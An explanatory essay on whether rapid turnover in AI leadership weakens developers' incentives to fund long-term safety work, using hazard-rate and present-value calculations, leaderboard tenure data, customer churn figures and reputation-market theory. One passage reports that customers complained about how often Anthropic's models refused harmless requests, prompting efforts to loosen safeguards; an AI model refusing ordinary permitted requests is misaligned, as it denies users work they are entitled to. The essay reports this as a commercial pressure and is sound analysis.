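# Does faster competitive turnover among AI firms weaken their incentive to invest in safety?

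## What the question asks and the economics it needs

Companies that develop advanced AI systems spend part of their money, staff time and computing power on making those systems less likely to cause harm. The leading company may change from one year to the next. Competitive turnover is the rate at which firms in a market lose their position to rivals, whether by losing their technical lead, losing customers or going out of business. According to the short-horizon argument, turnover may affect safety because many of a firm's gains from safety work arrive years after the work is done, and a firm that expects to lose its position soon may miss them.

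Suppose a developer has one of the strongest models on the market. Its researchers propose a three-year programme in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The programme needs a large team and a fixed share of the company's chips. If it succeeds, systems far more capable than today's will be safer to sell in year four. But rivals release stronger models every few months, and the company could use the same people and chips to build a model that competes with the next release. It has to decide whether to fund the programme when a rival may be the one selling those later systems.

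Real companies face this choice. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems over four years. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites this pledge as an early commitment of its kind. Companies also face the mismatch of speeds. In notes on its safety goals, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concedes that examining a new model's internal workings may take longer than the time left before the model's initial release.

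### What safety investment buys, and when

Safety investment is money, computing power, staff or time spent to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, wrote that it involves testing a system's safety and security during development, assessing its social effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. Delay counts as investment because a firm that waits gives up whatever it would have earned by being first. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the company's work into security against theft and tampering, safeguards against dangerous use, alignment, and policy.

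The trade-off is easiest to see in computing power. In Gan's model, a developer divides its chips among capability research, safety research and service to customers. A chip used for one of these can't be used for the others at the same time. The model starts from an assumed split of 5 percent for safety research, 50 percent for capability research and 45 percent for customers.

How turnover affects a firm's incentive to do a piece of safety work depends mostly on when the benefit arrives and who gets it. Some safety work benefits the firm almost at once. A chatbot that invents facts, for example, is both unsafe and a poor product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that such unreliability slows the adoption of AI in high-stakes work such as core banking, so a firm that fixed it would gain a substantial advantage. Fortune (2026) reported that many of Anthropic's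 precautions against catastrophe had also made its models more reliable and controllable, which had helped it win large companies as customers. Even a firm that expects to lead for only a year has good reason to pay for work like this.

Safety measures don't always help sales, though. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic was trying to loosen some of the safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers raised concerns about how often the models refused requests. A safeguard that stops an attacker mostly protects people who have no contract with the developer, while paying customers whose harmless requests it blocks see only the refusal.

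Other safety work prevents accidents that would otherwise be likely within a year or two. Developers test a model for misuse before release, watch for attackers afterwards and protect the model from theft. The firm benefits by avoiding losses. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, but the company that built the underlying model is affected only through the fee the agency is willing to pay for access. Tsoy finds that this company may underinvest in safety because its fees return only part of the value of its safety work. Tsoy's economic model covers lower-impact errors like this one and excludes catastrophes.

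Some safety research will bring its main benefit only with systems much stronger than those now on sale. An example is interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. VentureBeat reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The same article described nearer-term uses, such as explaining to a loan applicant why a bank's model rejected them, so even long-range research can earn a little money early. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that research adds to and that lowers risk at every later date. Knowledge gained early therefore lowers risk for longer, which is a reason to start soon, but it also means the spending comes well before most of the benefit.

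Some long-range research is closer to commercial use than others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Firms have refined it heavily, and Trout notes that it remains central to current systems. Trout expects the undersupply to be in exploratory work, such as designs for AI that would be safe from the ground up.

### Present value, the discount rate and the hazard rate

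A payment in three years is worth less to a firm than the same payment today, because the firm could put today's money to use in the meantime. The discount rate measures how much less. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $100 million due in three years has a present value of about $75 million (100 divided by 1.1 three times). A firm that is certain to receive the money should pay at most about $75 million for it now.

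A firm in a fast-changing market can't be certain how long it will keep its position. The displacement hazard, λ, is the rate per year at which a firm loses its position, given that it has held it so far. When λ is constant, the firm's expected tenure, or the average time it will keep its position, is 1/λ, so a hazard of 0.5 a year means an expected tenure of two years.

If the hazard rate is λ, the probability that a firm still holds its position after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. When λ is 0.5, this probability is 61 percent after one year and 22 percent after three. When λ is 0.1, which implies an expected tenure of ten years, it is 74 percent after three years. Mean tenure is longer than the typical firm's tenure because a few long survivors raise the average. When λ is 0.5, the mean is two years, but half of all firms lose their position within about 17 months.

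A constant hazard also means that the time a firm can expect to stay in the lead doesn't depend on how long it has already led, so a firm that has led for five years can expect two more, just like a firm that took the lead yesterday. Real markets may well differ, for instance because a long-standing leader's customers find it costly to switch, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic short. Gan uses a hazard rate for a permanent loss of human control over AI. That rate needs to be treated separately from λ, since a developer can lose its market position without any catastrophe.

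For the developer with the three-year programme, discounting at 10 percent reduces the value of the benefit by about a quarter. If a displaced firm gets nothing, a displacement hazard of 0.5 reduces the remaining value by more than three quarters. The short-horizon argument depends on this second reduction and on the assumption that a displaced firm gets nothing.

### What the firm would never collect

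Even if λ were zero and the company were sure to keep its position forever, it would tend to spend less on safety than would be best for society, because part of the benefit goes to other people. That part is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that an activity has for people not involved in it. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the car's buyer. They add that AI may harm future generations, who cannot penalise the company responsible.

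Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They write that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. In their example, someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, and the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the cost of developing the product does not include.

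Of the three features of harm in that list, only delay makes turnover matter. A harm spread thinly over millions of people, or one that nobody can pin on a particular company, weakens a firm's incentive to invest in safety whether its tenure is two years or fifty. A long-lived firm discounts a delayed cost but still expects to face it, whereas a short-lived one may expect to lose the business before the cost can damage it.

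Firms also spend less on safety research because its results, once shared, are much like a public good. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others (it is non-rival), and nobody can easily be shut out of it (it is non-excludable). *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a test of AI systems fits this definition once it is a public standard, because one group's use of it takes nothing from another's, and regulators and buyers benefit without having paid. The paper also argues that private firms produce too few such tests. A published alignment method is similar, and Trout calls the product of shared safety research "essentially a public good". A firm can keep its methods secret to keep more of the return, but then its rivals' systems stay less safe.

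That also matters to the firm, because an accident at one company can hurt others. In an October 2026 filing, Anthropic told prospective investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business (reported by Ortutay, 2026, in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The largest losses may also exceed what any company could pay. Anthropic warned in the same filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (reported by Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

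A hypothetical example shows why these points must come before turnover. Suppose a three-year safety programme costs $90 million and, at the end, brings the developer $100 million and the rest of society $500 million. At a 10 percent discount rate, the developer's share is worth about $75 million today, so even a developer certain to last forever would turn the programme down. The total benefit is worth about $450 million today, five times the cost. Slowing turnover would not change this developer's decision. If the programme cost $60 million instead, the same developer would fund it, but one that expected to lose its place in the market might not. Turnover reduces safety investment only in this second case.

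To measure the effect of turnover, we should therefore compare a firm's safety spending with what the same firm would spend if its position were secure, which may be far less than society would want. Turnover can take away only the part of the benefit from safety that the firm would otherwise have captured. Where that part is close to nothing, as it may be for some research on rare catastrophes, turnover can do little to weaken the firm's incentive to invest.

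Nobody has measured well how large the baseline shortfall is in AI. Trout cites a survey of machine-learning experts in which 70 percent said that safety research should have more or much more priority. When the question's examples included more common and milder harms, such as biased decisions, that total did not change, but fewer respondents chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. But opinions about priorities are weak evidence of what firms spend, and in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

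This analysis assumes that firms seek only profit. Askell and colleagues make that assumption as a kind of worst case, but say they do not find it plausible because the people who run and staff AI companies care about what their products do. Corporate law can also give a firm aims besides profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Such motives may raise a firm's baseline investment in safety, and may also make it care about benefits that arrive after it has lost its lead.

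### Number of rivals, intensity of competition and speed of turnover

Discussions of AI safety often refer simply to "competition", which can mean at least three things: the number of competitors, how hard they compete (how easily a lower price or a better product draws buyers from one to another), and turnover, or how often firms lose their place in the market. These can vary separately. Boeing and Airbus have divided the market for large airliners between them for decades, and they fight hard over orders, but turnover is close to nil. A big city has thousands of restaurants that open and close all the time, yet most of them hardly compete with one another because diners seldom cross town for a meal.

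Tsoy's model separates the number of firms (m) from the intensity of competition (γ, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the firms' products become closer substitutes). If all firms have the same costs, each firm's sales are proportional to 1/(2 + γ(m − 1)). Two firms with nearly interchangeable products (γ = 0.9) therefore each sell as much as each of ten firms with quite distinct products (γ = 0.1), since γ(m − 1) is 0.9 in both cases. Tsoy finds that competition among the firms that buy access to an AI model generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The model has no measure of turnover, because its firms invest, bargain and sell only once and so have no future market position to lose.

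Evidence about one of these quantities therefore can't be treated as evidence about another. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cites theory and studies from other fields to support the claim that firms in highly competitive markets underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little, and a product gains value as more people use it. This finding concerns the intensity of competition under particular cost conditions. It may hold even in a market with little turnover, such as one where the same four companies stay on top for thirty years.

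The race effect is a separate pressure to cut safety, which arises because speed raises the chance of beating a rival to a prize. It would act even on two firms that both expected to be in business a century from now. Askell and colleagues distinguish a race towards a definite endpoint from a perpetual race to stay ahead. They cite economic work in which perpetual races tend to end with one entrenched leader. The further ahead that leader is, the less it gains by trading safety for speed. So a contest can begin with intense racing and end with hardly any turnover.

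## What counts as turnover, and how fast it is in AI

A firm can lose its position in at least four ways, and in AI these happen at very different speeds. Its model can become outdated when a newer one does the same work better or more cheaply. The firm can lose the technical lead when a rival releases something more capable than anything it sells. It can lose customers, or it can go out of business by closing, going bankrupt or letting a larger company absorb its staff.

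Any of these can happen without the others. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it made its own GPT-4 Turbo model from the previous month outdated, so it lost nothing. In April 2026 OpenAI's models ranked first on a leading index of AI capability, but that month Anthropic overtook OpenAI among American business customers. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, which uses payments that US companies make through Ramp's corporate cards and bill-paying service, reports that 34.4 percent of businesses paid for Anthropic's models and 32.3 percent paid for OpenAI's. Anthropic had not led the capability index since September 2024. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, only about one business in 25 was paying for Anthropic's models in January 2025, so nearly all of its growth among these businesses came while another company had the top-scoring model.

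### How long a model stays on top

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. As of June 2026, none of the 17 leaders since then had lasted 100 days, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks.

Other measures give similar results. On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, the average leader stays in first place for about 35 days. Most leaders leave the top five within five months and the top ten in about seven, according to AIgazine's *AI models are losing their crown after just 35 days*. Sometimes no firm is clearly ahead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a tie between Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a coding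 index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

A model can stay on sale long after it loses the lead. Claude 3 Opus led Epoch's index for 40 days in early 2024, but Anthropic did not retire it until January 2026. Companies withdraw some models much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its developer interface that July.

### A hazard rate for the technical lead

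The short-horizon argument is about firms, but a new leading model often replaces one from the same firm. In eight of the 17 changes at the top of Epoch AI's index between March 2023 and June 2026, OpenAI replaced its own model. Counting only changes between companies gives ten spells in the lead. The dates below come from Epoch AI's list of record-setting models as of 1 September 2026.

| Company | Model that took the lead | Date | Days in the lead |
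|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
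| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 so far |

The displacement hazard rate is the number of times a firm lost the lead divided by the total time firms spent holding it. The ten spells add up to 1,267 days, or 3.47 years, and nine of them ended in a loss. Anthropic's latest spell had not ended, so it adds time but no loss. The hazard rate is therefore 9 divided by 3.47, or about 2.6 a year, and the expected tenure is its inverse, a little under five months. At that rate, a firm that took the lead today would have roughly one chance in 2,400 of keeping it without a break for three years.

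The estimate is rough because it rests on only nine events. A true rate anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.9 a year could plausibly have produced them, which means an expected tenure of between two and a half and ten months.

The ranking also counts any difference in score as a lead, and Epoch refits the index as it adds models and tests. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. The September version of Epoch's data also puts Fable 5 ahead, but another version puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. Without this handover, the hazard falls to about 2.3. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 handovers between companies up to November 2026, which would raise the hazard to about 3.3.

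A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats every loss as final. OpenAI lost the lead four times before March 2026, regained it within 84 days each time, and led for about 80 percent of the whole period. Based on the hazard rate, a forecast made in March 2023 would have correctly given OpenAI almost no chance of leading without a break for three years, but OpenAI was in the lead in March 2026. The rate also averages over very different firms. OpenAI's spells in the lead lasted 204 days on average, while Google's two lasted 16 and 23 days.

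### Customers leave more slowly

Ramp found in early 2026 that about 4 percent of business customers cancel each month at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If that continued, 61 percent would remain after a year and the average customer would stay for about two years. The hazard of losing any one customer is therefore about 0.5 a year, but a company can lose customers at that rate and still grow if it wins enough new ones.

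Individual models lose users much faster. Tunguz's *The AI Colander* reports that models keep between under 10 percent and about 40 percent of their users after five months, compared with roughly 90 percent for ordinary software. But someone who drops a model may be moving to the same company's next one, so this is better evidence of how fast models become outdated than of how fast firms lose customers.

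Market shares can also shift a lot without many customers leaving their supplier. In January 2026, 79 percent of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI, and Ramp concluded that Anthropic was growing mainly as a second supplier to companies that already used OpenAI. Switching may have become more common since then. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) cited a finding that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Even so, 52 percent of the businesses that used either company used both, up from the roughly 41 percent implied by January's figures, so paying both companies became more common as the lead changed hands.

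In August 2026 Anthropic led with 43.8 percent of businesses and OpenAI was second with 39.8 percent, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. OpenAI's share had risen since April, but part of the rise may be an artefact, because Ramp changed how it tracks vendors in between, as Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains. The series also covers only businesses that use Ramp, which may not be typical.

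ChatGPT still leads among consumers, but its share has shrunk. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reported Similarweb figures in which Google's Gemini rose from 7.3 to 26.7 percent of chatbot traffic over the same 12 months. However, The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reported that total visits to generative AI websites rose 70 percent in a year. At that rate, ChatGPT's visits would have fallen only if its share had dropped below about 46 percent. This threshold is approximate because the two sources cover slightly different periods.

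Opinion about which AI firm is winning changes faster than firms' customer lists do. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes OpenAI as looking unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, then Google as the company to beat, then Anthropic by the following spring. Managers who follow the same news may well feel less secure than their sales figures justify. The short-horizon argument depends on what managers expect, even when they are wrong.

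### Closures and absorptions

Several well-known AI start-ups have lost their independence or failed since 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. In June Amazon hired the chief executive and many of the staff of Adept, which was building AI agents. In August Google hired the founders of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and licensed its technology. All three companies carried on without many of the people who had built their models.

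Character.AI lasted another two years, then declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users (Futurism, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said the service would keep running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). So a firm can fail while its product and many of its users pass to someone else.

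None of these companies had led Epoch's index. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led it since GPT-4's release, and all three are still in business. Together they have accumulated about ten firm-years without an exit up to September 2026. That record is too short to comfortably rule out an expected life of only three and a half years, even for the leaders. If each had faced the corresponding hazard of 0.29 a year, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of seeing no exits.

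### What investors and suppliers seem to expect

Investors have priced at least one developer as though it will earn money for a long time. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its shares rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

Suppose Anthropic's profits are the same every year and investors discount them at 10 percent. If the profits last only five years, they must be about $460 billion a year to justify that price. If they last ten years, $285 billion is enough, and if they last forever, $175 billion. No company earned as much as $200 billion in 2025. If profits start low and grow, as buyers of the shares presumably expect, even more of the value lies in the later years. The price is hard to explain if Anthropic is likely to earn nothing after 2031.

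But the price doesn't show that Anthropic is likely to survive. A one-in-five chance of a company worth $8.75 trillion, with nothing otherwise, has the same average value. Investors also had reason for doubt, because SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) described Anthropic's dollar growth as having stalled in the quarter before the offering. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45 percent above it by 4 December. The valuation is some evidence that investors expect large profits in later years, but much weaker evidence about the chance that Anthropic survives until then.

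Long computing contracts also suggest that suppliers expect OpenAI to last more than a year or two, since they would hardly build data centres for it otherwise. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, and in November OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon. But a customer in trouble can renegotiate, and the supplier would then bear some of the loss.

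Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon do not need to lead in AI to survive, because they earn most of their money from advertising, software, cloud computing and retail. Of the four, only Google has led Epoch's index since March 2023, yet the other three have remained enormous businesses. If one of them fell far behind in AI, it would lose a product line and perhaps some growth, but it would still be there to suffer the consequences of a scandal ten years later.

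### What slows turnover and what speeds it up

The cost of training is probably the main barrier to new firms. According to Globaia, the computing power used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. A start-up can hire good researchers, but it also needs investors willing to pay for chips on that scale. This helps explain why only three companies have held the lead, even though it has changed so often. Data from existing users may give established developers a further advantage, though the size of that advantage is hard to judge from outside.

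Switching costs protect them less. Ramp points out that switching AI models is much easier than switching the system that holds a company's customer records, and businesses that already pay two suppliers can move work between them even more easily. Google and Microsoft have some indirect protection because they include AI in office software that companies already use. Ramp counted only 4.5 percent of businesses as paying Google for AI in spring 2026, but thinks this is probably too low because many get Gemini as part of a larger subscription.

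Rivals also catch up quickly. In Epoch's September data, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about five points behind the leader when it came out in July, a gap of four to five months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came out in June 2026 with a score between those of the leading models of October and November 2025. The economist DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge has really shrunk from 26 to 6 percent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The percentages mean little because the index has no natural zero, but the short time gaps support the conclusion.

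So far, cheap alternatives have put more visible pressure on prices than on the leaders' customer numbers. Ramp found that the effective price businesses pay per million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by late summer. Only 6.4 percent of businesses that spent money on AI used platforms offering open models, and some of those were probably using the platforms to reach closed ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of business customers at OpenAI or Anthropic to Chinese models. But Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, expects cheaper models to threaten both companies' revenue growth. Falling prices can also make a company's market position less profitable even if the company keeps it.

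The evidence suggests that models are replaced very quickly, the technical lead changes hands quickly, and the group of largest developers changes much more slowly. Turnover in customer shares is somewhere in between, since shares can shift by tens of percentage points in a year even though most customers stay. A large developer considering a three-year alignment programme should expect to lose the lead several times before the programme ends, but it will probably still be selling models at that point. A hazard of 2.6 a year would therefore greatly overstate its risk of losing the business that the programme is meant to benefit. A smaller developer that depends on its next funding round has much more reason to doubt that it will still be independent in three years.

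## The short-horizon argument, premise by premise

The short-horizon argument, that firms which expect to lose their position soon will spend less on safety, has four premises:

1. A firm invests in safety only as far as this raises the present value of its own profits.
2. Much of the return on safety investment comes late.
3. The firm collects that return only while it keeps its position.
4. Faster turnover shortens the time a firm keeps its position, however safe the firm is.

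If all four premises are true, faster turnover lowers safety investment. Premise 4 is that firms are displaced for reasons unrelated to safety, as when a rival's more capable model takes their customers. It would be false if customers reliably left careless firms and stayed with careful ones. The other three premises hold only for some firms and some kinds of safety work.

### What a delayed benefit is worth

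Suppose a safety programme will bring a firm an extra b dollars of profit a year, starting T years from now and lasting for as long as the firm keeps its position. Consider a short stretch of time, dt, that begins t years from now. The firm earns b·dt during it if it still has its position, which has a probability of e<sup>−λt</sup>. Discounting at a rate r multiplies the amount by e<sup>−rt</sup>. Adding up all such stretches from year T onwards gives the programme's value today:

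V = b · e<sup>−(r+λ)T</sup> / (r + λ)

The discount rate and the displacement hazard appear only as a sum. A firm that discounts at 10 percent and faces a hazard of 0.5 a year therefore places the same value on the programme as a firm with no risk of displacement and a discount rate of 60 percent.

Let b be $100 million, r be 0.10 and T be two years. The programme is worth about $335 million at a hazard of 0.1 and about $50 million, 85 percent less, at a hazard of 0.5. If the benefit began at once, the value would still fall, from $500 million to $167 million, because the firm expects to collect for fewer years. The two-year wait makes the fall larger because the firm may lose its position before it earns anything.

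A small change in turnover affects the programme's value most in stable markets. Raising the hazard from 0.1 to 0.11 lowers that value by about 7 percent, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers it by less than 4 percent.

Some field evidence suggests that people respond to this kind of risk. In *Hazards of Expropriation*, Jacoby, Li and Rozelle studied farm households in northeast China, where villages sometimes reallocated land. They estimated the risk of losing each plot and compared it with the household's use of organic fertiliser, which improves soil for a long time. Households used significantly less on plots they were more likely to lose. But the study also found that guaranteeing tenure would bring only minimal gains in efficiency.

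### Turnover changes the mix of spending

Suppose a capability project competes with the safety programme for people and chips. Like the safety programme, it earns $100 million a year, but its earnings start after six months. The table compares the two at four hazard rates.

| Displacement hazard (per year) | Safety programme, pays from year 2 | Capability project, pays from month 6 | Safety value divided by capability value |
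|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $335 million | $452 million | 0.74 |
| 0.29 | $118 million | $211 million | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | $50 million | $123 million | 0.41 |
| 2.6 | $0.2 million | $10 million | 0.02 |

The rate of 0.29 is about the highest exit hazard that fits the record of the three companies that have led in AI capability since 2023. The rate of 2.6 measures how often companies have lost the technical lead. A developer that treated each loss of the lead as the end of its business would find almost no long-term work worth funding, so it matters a great deal whether a firm expects to lose its business or only its technical lead.

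If each project costs $110 million and the firm can borrow freely, it funds both when the hazard is 0.1 but only the capability project when the hazard is 0.5. If the firm is limited by chips instead, it has to rank its projects, and the ratio in the last column shows how far safety falls in the ranking. That ratio depends only on r + λ and the 18-month difference in waiting time.

The example assumes that the capability project's benefit lasts as long as the safety programme's, which is generous to the capability project because new models become outdated quickly. If the capability benefit lasted only one year, the project would be worth $82 million at a hazard of 0.1, a quarter of the safety programme's value, and $56 million at 0.5, slightly more than the safety programme. Turnover reduces the value of long-lasting benefits the most, even without a delay before they start. One year may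 be too short, though, because developers use what they learn from one model to build the next.

Some safety work pays off sooner than some capability work. Suppose a new test for misuse starts to pay off after three months and a new data centre after two years, with the same annual benefit. As the hazard rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the test goes from being worth about 1.4 times as much as the data centre to about 2.9 times as much. Because turnover favours work that pays off soon, it can also shift money from research on future systems to safeguards for the models now on sale, even if a developer's total safety spending stays the same.

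These calculations hold λ fixed. In practice, a better model may help a firm keep its position, which would give capability work a further advantage that the table leaves out.

### Firms and managers with other aims

Premise 1 is the easiest to doubt, because many people who start and work at AI companies say they care about more than profit. Someone who wants AI to turn out well gains from a successful safety method even if a rival uses it.

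Suppose the programme also brings people outside the firm $500 million a year in benefits from year two, and the firm's leaders value each of those dollars at ten cents. If the method stays in use whichever firm leads the market, that concern adds about $409 million to the programme's value at any hazard rate. As the hazard rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the total falls from $745 million to $460 million, a drop of 38 percent, compared with 85 percent without that concern. Even a modest concern for others can therefore offset much of the effect of turnover, provided it guides the firm's decisions.

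Anthropic has tried to build such a concern into its legal structure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the company added a trust to its public benefit corporation to commit itself to safety while still earning profits for investors. Anthropic says in its 2026 share registration that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, and that the trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. A company set up by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The special shares that carry these powers give no claim on profits.

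It is less clear how firmly this structure binds the company. Before the offering, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had a power of termination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that in the filing Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company selling shares may have reason to do this, so the filing's tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do.

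Investors may also take such commitments into account when they value a company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit status could lead some investors to discount its stock. A discount would suggest that they expected the commitment to cost them money, and it would give Anthropic a reason to weaken the commitment. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune that OpenAI might ask state attorneys general to modify an October 2025 agreement if the company's structure prevented a reasonable valuation.

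A mission can also make a firm more worried about being displaced. Founders who believe their company is safer than its rivals may think the world will be worse off if their company loses the lead. They may then postpone slow safety research to keep up, even though they care about its benefits to others.

Managers may have shorter horizons than the firms they run. Edmans, Lewellen and Fang (2017) found that chief executives cut long-term investment and take actions that raise the share price in the short run when their shares vest and they become free to sell them. A manager who plans to sell shares next year may neglect a safety programme even at a firm that will last for decades, and slower turnover would do little to change that. Other managers may fund more research than shareholders want because they enjoy the prestige of running a large laboratory.

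### Safety work that pays early

Premise 2 is false for work that makes a model useful or easier to sell right away, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing facts. A reputation for care may also help a company hire researchers and reassure regulators before any long-term research succeeds.

This protects safety work from turnover more when the benefit is short-lived. If a reliability fix earns $100 million over the next year and nothing afterwards, its value falls only from $91 million to $75 million as the hazard rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If the firm receives the whole benefit the day it makes the fix, the hazard has no effect.

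A small early return protects a long-term programme much less. If a fifth of the original programme's annual benefit began at once and the rest after two years, the programme's value would still fall by 80 percent, from $368 million to about $73 million. Interpretability tools that banks can use today may help pay for research on future systems, but the firm could still lose most of that research's value if a rival displaced it.

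### Selling the firm before the benefit arrives

Premise 3 can fail when owners sell. Suppose a developer's owners know that a larger company will buy it in exactly two years. The $100 million a year from the safety programme will start on the day of the sale, so the owners will never collect any of it directly, but the sale price will reflect the developer's safety record.

A buyer who expected to keep the business forever and also discounted at 10 percent would pay $1 billion more for it because of the programme. That extra $1 billion is worth $819 million to the present owners today, as much as the programme would be worth if they kept the firm forever. If the buyer faced a displacement hazard of 0.1 after the purchase, it would pay only $500 million more, worth $409 million today. Both figures depend on how long the buyer expects the benefit to last, and the sellers' horizon does not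 affect them.

A change of owner therefore doesn't weaken the incentive to invest if the sale price reflects the investment's value. But a firm whose customers have already left for a better model may have little to sell. The Chinese farm households had a similar problem. Villages owned the land, so a household could not sell a plot it was about to lose.

Many displaced firms would recover some of the programme's value. Suppose a displaced developer can sell its technology and team for half of what the safety programme would still earn for a secure buyer. The programme's value then falls from $577 million to $435 million as the hazard rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a drop of 25 percent instead of 85 percent. But this assumes that the buyer can use the work. A method that suits only the displaced firm's models may be worthless to the company that displaced it.

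An investor who plans to sell their shares next year still has reason to care about the company's profits in year five if buyers will pay more for the shares because of those expected profits. But buyers will pay less if they think a rival may displace the company before then. The share price can therefore give impatient shareholders a reason to care about long-term profits, but only to the extent that buyers expect the company to last long enough to earn them.

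### The trade in good names

Economists have studied a similar problem in the sale of reputations. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models a firm whose only asset is its name, which carries its record. In this model, names always have buyers because customers can't see when one changes hands. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001) shows that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so a careless owner has less to sell.

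*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis 2002) examines whether sellers who are about to retire have a reason to keep working hard. In its model, each seller works for two periods. Clients pay in advance, so effort benefits sellers only by improving their record. Some sellers are reliable, while others are opportunists who succeed only if they make a costly effort. When nobody can buy or sell business names, opportunists make no effort in their last period.

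When names can be traded, a retiring seller who succeeds can sell the name. In equilibrium, its price equals the extra income that a successful name will earn in the next period. A young seller who succeeds keeps the name and earns that extra income directly. Old and young sellers therefore have the same reason to work hard, and Tadelis calls their incentives "ageless". This is the best argument that a short stay in the market need not make anyone careless.

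But trade also makes a good name less informative, because opportunists can buy one. Suppose half of all sellers are reliable and succeed 80 percent of the time, while opportunists make no effort and always fail. In Tadelis's equations, a good name raises a seller's income by 50 percent of the value of a success if names can't be traded, but by only 33 percent if they can and new sellers of both kinds are equally likely to buy good ones. Trade gives sellers near retirement an incentive they would otherwise lack, but it leaves younger sellers with less to gain from a good record.

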